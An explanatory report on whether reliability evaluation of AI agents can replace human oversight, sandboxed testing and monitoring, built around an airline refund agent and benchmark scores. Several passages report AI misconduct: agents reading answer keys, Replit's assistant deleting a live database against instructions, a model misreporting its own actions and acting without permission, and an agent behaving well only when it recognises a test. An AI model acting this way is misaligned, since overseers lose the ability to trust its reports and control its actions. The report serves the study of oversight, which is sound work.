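# Can Reliability Evaluation Replace Human Oversight, Sandboxed Testing and Monitoring of AI Agents?

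## The question and the practices it compares

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over several steps. Researchers now use reliability evaluation to measure more than an agent's average success rate. They run the same task several times, reword the instructions, make a tool fail on purpose and record how much damage the agent does when it goes wrong. Organisations that use agents also have people approve or reverse the agents' actions, test agents in isolated environments and monitor their behaviour once they are in use. The question is whether good reliability results can replace these precautions or only add to them.

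### A refund agent

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's AI customer service agent to cancel her trip and refund her money. The agent asks for her details, looks up the booking, checks it against the airline's refund policy, and asks her to confirm. It then cancels the reservation, which sends the money back to her card.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on almost exactly this job. A language model plays the traveller, and the agent works on an invented database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The written policy lets the agent cancel any trip within 24 hours of booking or after the airline has cancelled the flight. Business-class travellers can cancel at any time. Everyone else needs travel insurance and a reason it covers. The cancellation tool does not check these rules, so if the agent misreads the policy, the refund still goes through.

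*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds two rules to a similar example. The agent must verify the caller's identity and pass any refund above $500 to a supervisor. Suppose the airline adopts both rules.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a Singapore government guide, distinguishes two things that determine how much such an agent can do: its action-space and its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions open to the agent. It depends mostly on the agent's tools, so taking away the cancellation tool shrinks it. Autonomy is how far the agent can choose when and how to act. It depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved, so making a clerk approve each cancellation lowers it. Testing the agent changes neither, although the airline may decide to change one or both after seeing the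 results.

### The five practices

**Reliability evaluation** means structured tests of how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent performs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, wrote five paraphrases of every instruction and made tools fail with a probability of 20%, then condensed the results into twelve metrics. One of their examples shows why an average success rate is not enough: an airline's agent receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. Another agent might also succeed 60% of the time, but always on the same kinds of request, so the airline could route the remaining kinds to staff. It cannot do this with the inconsistent agent, because it cannot tell in advance which requests will go wrong.

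A reliability result also needs stated operating conditions, meaning the users, tasks, tools and environment it applies to. Rabanser and colleagues explain that in classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a given period under given conditions. They do not think this definition transfers directly to agents, which handle open-ended requests in software that keeps changing. For the refund agent, a careful tester would at least name the version of the refund policy and the booking system used in the test.

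*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines **human oversight** as the ways in which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. The phrase "human in the loop" can refer to many different jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, lists setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, stepping in during a run, inspecting the finished work and investigating an incident. At the airline, a manager who writes the refund policy, a clerk who approves a $700 refund and an auditor who reads last week's chats all exercise oversight, but only the clerk can stop that particular refund.

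The clerk's job is per-action approval, in which a person allows or refuses each proposed action. This works only if the agent asks before it does anything irreversible. Otherwise, according to the survey, the person has been notified but has no control. The clerk also needs to see and read the fare class, the insurance and the traveller's reason, but people tend to stop reading such details after approving many requests (approval fatigue).

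**Sandboxed testing** means running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its actions can affect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the examples of restricting an AI system's ability to post to the internet or edit a computer's files. The invented airline in τ-bench is also a sandbox, since a wrong refund there changes a record but costs nobody any money. Reliability evaluation often happens inside a sandbox, but the evaluation measures reliability, while the sandbox limits the damage the agent can do. Sandboxed testing doesn't have to include measurement. For example, staff could spend an afternoon trying to talk the agent into improper refunds on a copy of the booking system without computing any scores.

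Some of these limits can stay in place during live work. For example, if the payment system rejects any refund above $500 that the agent issues without a supervisor's approval, the limit holds even when the agent ignores its instructions. In this report, "containment" means limits of this kind on a working agent.

NIST, the US standards agency, uses **monitoring** in a broad sense. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any type of measurement once a system is at least partly in operation. Its six categories range from security to large-scale effects on people, and one covers whether the system continues to work as intended. In the narrower sense, monitoring means observing a deployed agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, to detect failures and respond to them. For example, a program that suspends the agent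 after forty refunds to one card in an hour is a monitor. Under the τ-bench policy, a refund takes five to seven business days to arrive, so an airline that can recall payments might still stop a bad refund after the agent has issued it.

**Ongoing performance assessment** is slower and means measuring the agent's quality repeatedly to learn whether the earlier test results still hold. Staff might grade a sample of closed refund cases every month, or rerun the original tests after the airline rewrites its fare rules. The usual reason is drift, a change over time in tasks, tools, data or the model that makes old measurements outdated. A monthly sample comes too late to prevent a particular traveller's refund from going wrong, but it may reveal that the agent has been misreading a new fare class since its introduction.

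| Practice | When it acts | What it gives evidence about | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability evaluation | Before release, and again after changes | Test cases, usually with a full record of the agent's actions | Nothing directly; a poor result can hold back a release |
| Human oversight | Before, during or after an action | Whatever the reviewer's screen shows | A single refund, if the request comes first; the rest of a run, if a person takes over |
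| Sandboxed testing | Before release | Behaviour inside the isolated copy | Effects on anything outside the copy |
| Monitoring | During a run and soon after | Real actions, as far as the logs record them | The next action, and sometimes the current one |
| Ongoing performance assessment | Afterwards, at intervals | Samples of real cases and repeated tests | No past action; it can lead the airline to restrict or withdraw the agent |

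Working deployments combine these practices. Southwest Airlines began introducing a service assistant in November 2025, according to *Southwest Airlines gives every traveler always-on service with Agentforce* (2026), a page by the vendor, Salesforce. The assistant answers questions about refunds but sends travellers to the booking site to change a reservation, which tightly limits its action-space. Southwest released the assistant in phases and tracks how it behaves. The assistant hands a conversation to staff after two failed attempts at clarification, or at once if safety or legal issues come up. We can't tell from this arrangement which part Southwest could safely drop.

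### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Much of the disagreement depends on the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the outcome by itself.

The τ-bench refund policy contains both necessary and sufficient conditions. The agent may cancel a trip only if the traveller has not yet flown any part of it, so an unused ticket is necessary. It is not sufficient, because an unused economy ticket booked last month without insurance, on a flight that still operates, does not qualify. If the ticket is unused, having booked it within the past 24 hours is sufficient, whatever the fare or insurance. Booking that recently is not necessary, since a business-class traveller can cancel much later.

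Yao and colleagues score an agent on each episode by checking whether the final database matches the correct one and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. They concede that passing this check "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for success. An agent could make the right change without first asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy but leaves no trace in the database. Rabanser and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent skips the identity check because the caller volunteers a booking reference. The caller is the account holder and no harm follows, but a stranger who guessed a reference could gain access the same way. A tester can find both faults by reading the whole conversation.

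Good reliability results are necessary for release if the airline should not let the agent issue refunds without them, and sufficient if it needs nothing else. Rabanser and colleagues consider such results necessary but not sufficient. They warn that treating reliability evaluation as sufficient could serve to justify premature deployment.

How good the results must be is a separate question that depends on the safeguards around the agent. On their account, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own. A refund agent that only drafts decisions for a clerk could therefore be deployed with scores that should rule out an agent that issues refunds by itself.

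### Three meanings of "replace"

"Can evaluation replace oversight?" sounds like a single question, but people use it for at least three.

**Test results alone decide release.** A release gate is a rule that an agent may enter service, or gain more freedom, only after meeting set conditions. In this meaning, test scores are the only condition. If the agent clears the airline's threshold, neither a manager's judgement nor results from a limited pilot can hold the release back. A threshold can also be one requirement among others, as when Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores before an agent moves from a sandboxed pilot to production.

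**The airline uses test results to justify removing the person from individual decisions.** A clerk no longer approves refunds. The tests give the airline grounds for leaving each decision to the agent itself or to a second automated check. They don't do the clerk's job themselves, since a test completed in March cannot stop a refund in June.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a real shift from human approval to automated review. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask users to approve actions one at a time. Since August 2026, after several months of testing, a classifier has reviewed these actions by default on several plans. The classifier is an automated check that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent returns to manual approval. Anthropic states that the classifier does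 not eliminate risk, and still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems on which a live service runs.

Human oversight can also be reduced gradually, with testing used to set how much each agent gets. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a method that tests an agent together with a rule for when people review its work, and selects the cheapest rule that meets a reliability target. In one comparison, two agents needed 39.2% and 29.6% human review to qualify at the same 76% target, so the better agent would get less oversight.

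**Test results make containment and monitoring unnecessary.** The airline would lift the $500 block in the payment system, switch off the program that detects odd patterns, and rely on the test scores. This claim is far stronger than the one about the clerk. It requires future failures to be so rare or mild that limiting and detecting them is not worthwhile.

An airline can consistently remove the clerk who checks its agent's refunds while keeping containment and monitoring and refusing to let tests alone decide release. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 refunds a day and gets ten wrong, and a hurried clerk who checks every refund catches one of the ten. Removing the clerk raises the daily errors from nine to ten. The airline may well accept that for small refunds and move the clerk to difficult cases. But with ten wrong refunds a day, it still wants a cap on each payment and an alarm when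 errors cluster. The comparison with the clerk also does not settle whether the agent should have entered service, because a manager deciding on release has to ask what the tests left out, such as a kind of fraud that no simulated traveller attempted.

Conversely, an airline could release an agent based only on its test scores and still have a clerk approve every refund it proposes. So to assess a claim that evaluation "replaces oversight", readers need to know which practice evaluation would replace and for which decision.

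The debate has three main positions. Rabanser and colleagues hold that reliability evaluation should complement, not replace, human oversight, sandboxed testing, monitoring and ongoing assessment. Anthropic represents the view that a well-tested automated check can take over routine approvals where it stops more dangerous actions than human reviewers do. Mitchell and colleagues want to keep people in charge of oversight and redesign the work around the attention, judgement and skill it requires.

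## How the reliability of an AI agent is measured

In classical engineering, reliability is a single number, the chance that a system works without failure for a set time in set conditions. If an airline's refund agent mishandled one refund in a thousand, with each error independent of the others, the airline could calculate that the chance of getting through a day of 2,000 refunds without an error was 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 14%.

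Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this number properly for AI agents. To count failures, engineers must agree on what a failure is, which is hard when an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, or produce a result that looks fine but breaks an unstated rule. They also need an operational profile, meaning the mix of demands the system will face. An agent may come across any web page, tool or instruction, so there is no fixed mix over which to average a failure rate. The operating conditions, including the surrounding software, the data and users' behaviour, also keep changing.

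These objections are strongest for a general-purpose assistant. An airline that uses an agent for refunds has a written policy and years of past requests, so it could define most failures and estimate the mix of future requests fairly well. It would still have to redo the estimate whenever the policy, the booking system or the model behind the agent changed.

Rabanser and colleagues expect the field to need the formal definition eventually. For now they offer a "working operationalization", a set of behavioural measures that a tester can compute today. They surveyed safety standards in industries such as aviation, nuclear power, cars and rail, and found four concerns that recurred under different names. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way each time it runs under identical conditions. Robustness is whether it copes when conditions depart from the normal. Predictability is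 whether it recognises when it is likely to fail. Safety is how bad the consequences are when it fails. Each of the twelve metrics measures one of these four dimensions on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

The twelve metrics exclude uptime and ease of repair, which depend more on the servers than on the agent, and do not test deliberate attacks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent metrics, counts resistance to such attacks as a further kind of robustness. They include prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions that get the agent to carry out an unauthorised task. A refund agent could therefore do well on all twelve metrics and still follow instructions that a traveller has hidden in a booking note. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also adds recoverability and governability for systems that retain memory or act on the outside world.

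### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures how similar an agent's results are across repeated attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds in half of its attempts.

Two agents can both succeed 60% of the time on ten tasks but differ widely in outcome consistency. If one agent always solves the same six tasks and always fails the other four, it scores 1 on every task and 1 overall. If the other has a 60% chance of success on every task, its true score is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 on each task and 0.04 overall.

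A tester doesn't know the true probability, though, and has to estimate it from a few runs. With five runs per task, the erratic agent's expected score is about 0.23, well above its true score of 0.04. All five runs agree 8.8% of the time, for a score of 1. They split four to one 33.6% of the time, for a score of 0.36, and three to two the remaining 57.6%, for a score of 0.04. The weighted average is 0.232. In general, using K runs raises the expected score above the true score by 4p(1 − p)/K, so with fifty runs per task the erratic agent's expected score would fall to about 0.06.

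Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard on which the team publishes its scores, describes an earlier formula that produced scores that were too low. It gave 0 to every task on which the runs disagreed, even one that the agent solved four times out of five. After four readers pointed out the mistake, the team switched to the present formula, which describes the runs that took place but does not estimate the agent's underlying tendency. That is reasonable for comparing agents with the same number of runs. However, a score from a handful of runs is likely to be too high, which matters to an airline that wants to know how its agent will treat next month's travellers.

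Yao and colleagues, who built τ-bench, use a related measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. Capability tests often report pass@k instead, the chance that it succeeds in at least one of k attempts. For the agent that always solves the same six tasks, both measures are 60% for any k. For the erratic agent, pass^k is about 8% and pass@k is about 99% when k is five.

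Two further metrics compare trajectories, the sequences of actions that an agent takes. Distributional trajectory consistency depends only on how often each type of action occurs. The tester calculates the proportion of each action type in every run, measures the distance between each pair of runs with a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and subtracts the average distance from 1. Sequential trajectory consistency also depends on the order of the actions. For each pair of runs, the tester counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other and divides by the length of the longer sequence. The tester then subtracts the average result from 1.

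Suppose the refund agent looks up the booking, checks the policy, asks for confirmation and cancels. In another run, it asks for confirmation before it checks the policy. Both runs contain the same actions in the same proportions, so the distributional score is 1. The sequential score is 0.5, because two of the four steps must be substituted to turn one sequence into the other. An auditor would care about the difference, because in the second run the traveller agreed to a cancellation before the agent knew whether a refund was due. For other tasks, varying the sequence can be useful, and Rabanser and colleagues let users drop trajectory consistency for open-ended creative work.

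Resource consistency measures how much cost, running time and the number of calls vary between runs of the same task. For each resource, the tester divides the standard deviation by the mean, then averages these ratios and raises e to the negative of that average. An average ratio of 0.2 gives a score of 0.82. The overall consistency score weights outcomes, trajectories and resources equally, so two thirds of it doesn't measure whether the agent gets the same result each time.

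### Robustness and predictability

All three robustness metrics divide the agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. To measure fault robustness, the tester makes tools time out or return errors. To measure environment robustness, the tester changes the format of information but not its content, for example by renaming the field flight_number to flightNumber or writing 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM. To measure prompt robustness, the tester rewords the instructions. Rabanser and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o paraphrase them as a hurried user might, with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences. In one of their examples, a long and careful question about a census becomes "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"

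These scores are ratios, so a weak agent can get a high one. An agent that solves 20% of tasks in both conditions scores 1, the same as an agent that solves 90% in both.

To measure predictability, the tester asks the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. More refined methods exist, but many need access to a model's internal probabilities, which companies rarely give their customers. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. To score it, the tester groups the tasks by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtracts the weighted average gap from 1. If the agent is 90% confident on a group of tasks and succeeds on 55% of them, the gap is 0.35.

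Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The tester pairs every success with every failure and computes the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Random ratings would give about 0.5. An airline that wanted to send only doubtful refunds to its staff would need an agent with good discrimination, since good calibration on average doesn't help identify the doubtful ones.

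The last predictability metric uses the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. The tester takes the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), squares it, averages over all tasks and subtracts the result from 1. Rabanser and colleagues use this number alone as their overall predictability score. However, a score near 0.8 can mean very little. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always states a confidence of 70% scores 0.79, even though its ratings don't help anyone decide which refunds to check. An agent with the same success rate that states 95% when it succeeds and 30% when it fails scores 0.97.

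### Safety

Compliance is the share of runs in which the agent breaks none of a list of rules. For τ-bench, the rules include verifying the customer's identity, charging and refunding the right amounts, making no unauthorised changes and following the policy even when a customer threatens to complain. GPT-4o reads the record of each run, looks for violations and rates the severity of errors from 0 to 10.

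Rabanser and colleagues turn these ratings into weights: 0.25 for a rating from 1.5 to 5.5, 0.5 for one above 5.5 and up to 8, and 1 for anything higher. Only the worst error in a run counts. The harm score is 1 minus the average weight across the runs that broke a rule, so a higher harm score means less harm. The two metrics combine into

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score).

The subtracted part is the probability of a violation times its average severity, which is a long-established way of calculating risk.

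Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its runs, always with the highest severity. Its compliance is 0.99 and its harm score is 0, so its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Another agent breaks a rule in 4% of its runs, always with the lowest severity. Its compliance is 0.96 and its harm score is 0.75, so its safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. The two agents get the same safety score even though the first might wipe the airline's booking records in one run out of a hundred, while the second makes small mistakes that a clerk could fix in a minute.

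The two agents tie because the worst error on this scale weighs only four times as much as a minor one. The actual harm can differ by far more. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, the severity of agent failures is commonly heavy-tailed, meaning that most are benign but some are catastrophic. An airline could give severe errors more weight, but it would then have to decide how many mishandled refunds are as bad as one lost database.

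The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because violations are a "tail phenomenon" that an average would hide. If safety made up a quarter of the total, a fall from 1.00 to 0.99 would lower the total by only 0.0025. That change would be easy to miss, even though the agent might now cause a catastrophe in one of every hundred runs. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, so that good scores elsewhere cannot offset any decline. This only partly solves the problem, because the separate safety score also averages frequent small harms with rare large ones. An airline would also want to see compliance and the harm score separately, and to read the records of the worst runs.

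### What the 15 models scored

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, some answer keys required cancellations that the policy forbade. The team also used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. People typically answer more than 90% of GAIA questions correctly.

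The paper's protocol specifies five runs and five paraphrases per task and a 20% fault rate in tool calls. The team set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero where the model supported it. At that setting, the remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding differences and server load.

Most of the scores below come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and *Benchmark* page for GAIA. Each cell lists the τ-bench score, then the GAIA score.

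| Model (release) | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% / 12.9% | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.98 / 0.86 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 71.8% / 52.5% | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% / 33.2% | 0.80 / 0.59 | 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.78 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
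| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 82.1% / 76.2% | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% / 62.8% | 0.84 / 0.61 | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 80.8% / 79.2% | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid gains in capability. This conclusion fits consistency and robustness better than predictability. On Princeton's tracker, overall reliability averaged over both benchmarks ranges from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.87 for the best agent. Between those two agents, consistency rises from 0.72 to 0.82, robustness from 0.92 to 0.94, and predictability from 0.43 to 0.84. Predictability, which partly depends on accuracy, therefore accounts for about three quarters of the overall difference.

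#### Consistency results

Across the 15 agents, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Every agent scores higher on distributional than on sequential trajectory consistency, meaning that agents choose much the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models have more ways of solving a task and therefore vary more between runs.

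Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a success rate of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795 for GPT-5.2. The model is therefore much closer to the agent in the worked example that always fails the same tasks than to the erratic one.

However, the τ-bench scores on the tracker seem to come from three runs per task, not five. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% corresponds to 62 successes in 78 attempts (three for each of the 26 tasks), and no whole number of successes in 130 attempts, or five per task, gives that percentage. With three runs, the erratic agent would have an expected reading of 0.36, so the comparison with GPT-5.2 still holds, but less strongly. GPT-5.2's score would then mean that it had mixed results on six of the 26 tasks, and GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 would mean mixed results on five, a difference of one task. Three identical results are also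 weak evidence that an agent is consistent on a task, since an agent with a 90% chance of success gets three successes in a row 73% of the time.

Consistency scores can mislead when read without accuracy. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku has an outcome consistency of 0.84 and GPT-5.5 only 0.60, but Haiku scores higher because it gets nearly every question wrong every time. GPT-5.5 answers far more questions correctly. It is also far less consistent on GAIA than on τ-bench. Its resource consistency of 0.61 on GAIA implies a typical spread in resource use of about 49% around the mean, compared with about 17% on τ-bench. The team thinks the narrow set of possible actions in τ-bench may make consistent behaviour easier, which is mildly encouraging for an airline whose own agent has a similarly narrow job.

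#### Robustness results

Most agents score close to 1 on fault and environment robustness, and Rabanser and colleagues describe them as handling technical failures gracefully. The fault test makes 20% of calls fail, but according to the paper's pseudocode, most of these errors never reach the agent. The testing software first retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so the agent sees an error in only about 2.1% of calls. In a task with ten calls, it has about a 19% chance of seeing any error at all. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence about how an agent would cope with a booking system that stays down for an hour.

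Reworded instructions reduce accuracy more. Prompt robustness averages between 0.76 and 0.96 across the agents, but some score much lower on GAIA. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69 there, meaning its accuracy dropped from 46.7% to about 32% when the questions were phrased casually. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88, equivalent to a drop from 79.2% to about 70%. Most of the leading models lose little accuracy on τ-bench, where a reworded refund request still leads to one of a few possible tool calls. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of a question can lead the agent to run a different web search.

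#### Predictability results

Newer models are much better calibrated than older ones, which were badly overconfident, but their discrimination has not improved as much. On GAIA, calibration improved from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence is closer to its overall success rate but less useful for identifying which answers are wrong. On τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash's discrimination is 0.52, hardly better than chance.

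The overall predictability score can hide this. An agent that always states its own average success rate, a, scores 1 − a(1 − a), which increases with accuracy when a is above one half. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the agent a predictability score of 0.844. If GPT-5.5 had stated its average success rate, 79.5%, after every task, it would have scored 0.837. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.83 on the same tasks and would have reached 0.85 by that method. An agent doesn't know its success rate in advance, so coming close to these figures is some achievement. But the score's dependence on accuracy conflicts with the paper's description of its metrics as independent of raw accuracy, and an airline choosing between agents would learn more from the discrimination score.

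#### Safety results

Safety on τ-bench has improved most clearly. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a compliance of 0.359, which means the agent broke at least one rule in nearly two thirds of its runs. GPT-5.5's compliance is 0.936. Wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation across all models, which is a concern for anyone who wants an agent to handle money.

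GPT-5.5's harm score is 0.400, and its safety score is 0.962 (1 − 0.064 × 0.6). Its violations had an average severity of 0.6. Since the only possible weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, at least one violation must have had a weight of 1, which readers couldn't tell from the safety score alone. If the tracker's figures do come from 78 runs, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five of them.

Nearly every agent has a safety score of 1.00 on GAIA, which mainly involves finding answers and so gives agents few chances to do damage. The harm scores are almost all exactly 0.50 or 1.00, and because compliance is so close to 1, they are based on a handful of violations or none.

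### Limits of the study

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also used only one scaffold per benchmark, meaning the software that presents tools to the model and carries out its tool calls. The same model could have a quite different reliability profile in another scaffold. The scores therefore apply only to a particular combination of model, scaffold and benchmark, and an airline would have to run the tests again on its own agent.

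Using an AI judge matters most for the best agents, because they commit so few violations. If GPT-4o missed one violation of the highest severity in GPT-5.5's 78 runs, the true safety score would be 0.949 instead of 0.962. The paper leaves human validation of the safety metrics to future work, so the size of such errors is unknown. Running agents at temperature zero may also make them look more reliable than they would be in practice, since some need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy.

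Flaws in a benchmark can distort reliability scores in either direction. When the Princeton team dropped the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved for nearly every agent, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. GAIA's flaws could inflate scores instead. Agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and many had gone straight to websites hosting copies of them. The final results come from a version that closes these loopholes.

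The newest model in those results is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was still the newest on the tracker in late November 2026. Princeton had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it updated the tracker. The update added several models to a version of the study that ended in January 2026. These models showed small improvements on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

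It is harder to establish whether such scores would have prevented real accidents. Rabanser and colleagues examine three known failures, including one in which the coding company Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database against explicit instructions. They conclude that their metrics could have exposed each weakness before release. For the Replit case, they cite the harm score and tests of whether an agent still obeys the ban on deletion when it is reworded. This is plausible, but they matched the metrics to the accidents afterwards and did not run the tests on the systems involved. A tester who did not know about the accident would have had to include a task in which the agent could delete the database, and run it enough times for the agent to do so.

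## The case that evaluation is necessary but not sufficient

Rabanser and colleagues want reliability evaluation to complement other precautions, not replace them. They warn that developers can game the metrics, that an agent can score well while pursuing goals its users don't share, and that companies can use good scores to justify deploying an agent too early.

If better tests could remove these risks, evaluation might one day be sufficient. Otherwise, some other precautions will remain necessary however good the tests become.

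### Gaming, wrong aims and early release

A developer can raise some of the twelve metrics by making an agent worse. If an agent solves 80% of carefully worded requests and 72% of reworded ones, its developer could raise its prompt robustness from 0.9 to 1 by lowering its success rate on the carefully worded ones to 72%. An agent can inflate its calibration just as easily by stating its average success rate as its confidence every time. Anyone who also looked at accuracy and discrimination would notice both tricks.

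A developer can also get a misleading score without meaning to cheat. Suppose the airline releases a version of its refund agent only if it breaks no rule in 78 independent test runs. A version that breaks a rule in 2% of its runs has about a 21% chance of passing. If the developer submits five equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 69%.

The airline could largely solve this by retesting the winning version on new requests. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new tasks and vary the environment, partly because agents can look up the answers to fixed tasks. Gaming is mostly a weakness of current tests. If an outside tester used new tasks and kept them secret, a developer could hardly raise the score without making the agent better at that kind of task.

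A more fundamental problem is that an agent with the wrong aims can pass a reliability evaluation. Rabanser and colleagues leave value alignment out of their study and use "safety" to mean only that an agent's operational failures have limited consequences. Suppose the refund agent has learned to keep refund costs low. It correctly handles every traveller who asks for a refund, but when the airline cancels a flight, it offers a voucher to anyone who doesn't mention money. If every simulated traveller explicitly asks for a refund, the agent gets full marks.

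A tester who thinks of this possibility can easily add travellers who don't know their rights. But many different aims can produce the same behaviour in any given set of tests, and the difference appears only in situations the tests left out. An agent that recognises a test might also behave well only during tests. For an agent that may receive any request and use any tool, more tests reduce this uncertainty but can't eliminate it. A refund agent with few tools and a $500 limit is a much easier case, because the airline could test most of what the agent can do, and its aims would matter less.

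The worry about early release is different in that it concerns how people use scores. It gives a reason for caution when the people reading the scores would profit from a release. But it can't show that evaluation is insufficient, because a release based on good scores is premature only if those scores were not enough to justify it. The same worry applies to human oversight, since a company could just as easily justify a premature release by promising that a person will check the agent's work.

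A more practical reason to combine evaluation with other precautions is that some of the metrics are useful only if the airline has those precautions in place. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could let an agent with good discrimination act alone on the half of its answers it is most confident about, and send the rest to human reviewers. Without clerks to review those answers, the airline would have little use for the discrimination score.

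### What a pass and a fail can justify

If passing a test is necessary for release, a failure is enough to hold an agent back, but a pass alone doesn't justify releasing it. A numerical example shows how useful a pass still is.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 new versions of the refund agent have a serious fault. The airline's tests catch 16 of them and miss four, and also wrongly fail four of the 80 sound versions. Of the 20 versions that fail, 16 are faulty, so a failed version has an 80% chance of a serious fault. Of the 80 that pass, four are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a serious fault from 20% to 5%.

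Withholding a version that fails the evaluation is an easy decision, because doing so by mistake mainly causes a delay. Whether a 5% chance of a serious fault is acceptable depends on how much damage a faulty version could do before someone stopped it. The airline may accept that risk if it has a cap on each payment and an alarm for unusual refunds, but probably shouldn't otherwise. For an agent that only answers questions about baggage allowances, passing the evaluation might be enough, so "not sufficient" is too strong as a rule for every agent.

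A failed test justifies withholding an agent only if the test itself is sound, unlike the τ-bench tasks with faulty answer keys.

#### The GPT-6.1 Astra case

Test results can stop a release, as they recently did with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 September, reported that OpenAI had abandoned the launch because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing. Zeff called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a model over safety.

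Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas and not reliable enough to release safely. It didn't always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

Princeton's metrics might have caught only part of this. A compliance check can detect an agent that acts without permission if the tester has included that rule. But none of the twelve metrics directly measures whether an agent reports its own actions honestly. OpenAI has separate alignment tests, which assess whether a model does what people intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the predecessor's tests and safeguards, reports that these alignment tests cover whether a model obeys restrictions, whether it deceives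 users and how it behaves in realistic work environments. An airline that used only reliability scores could miss the kind of dishonesty that helped to stop this release.

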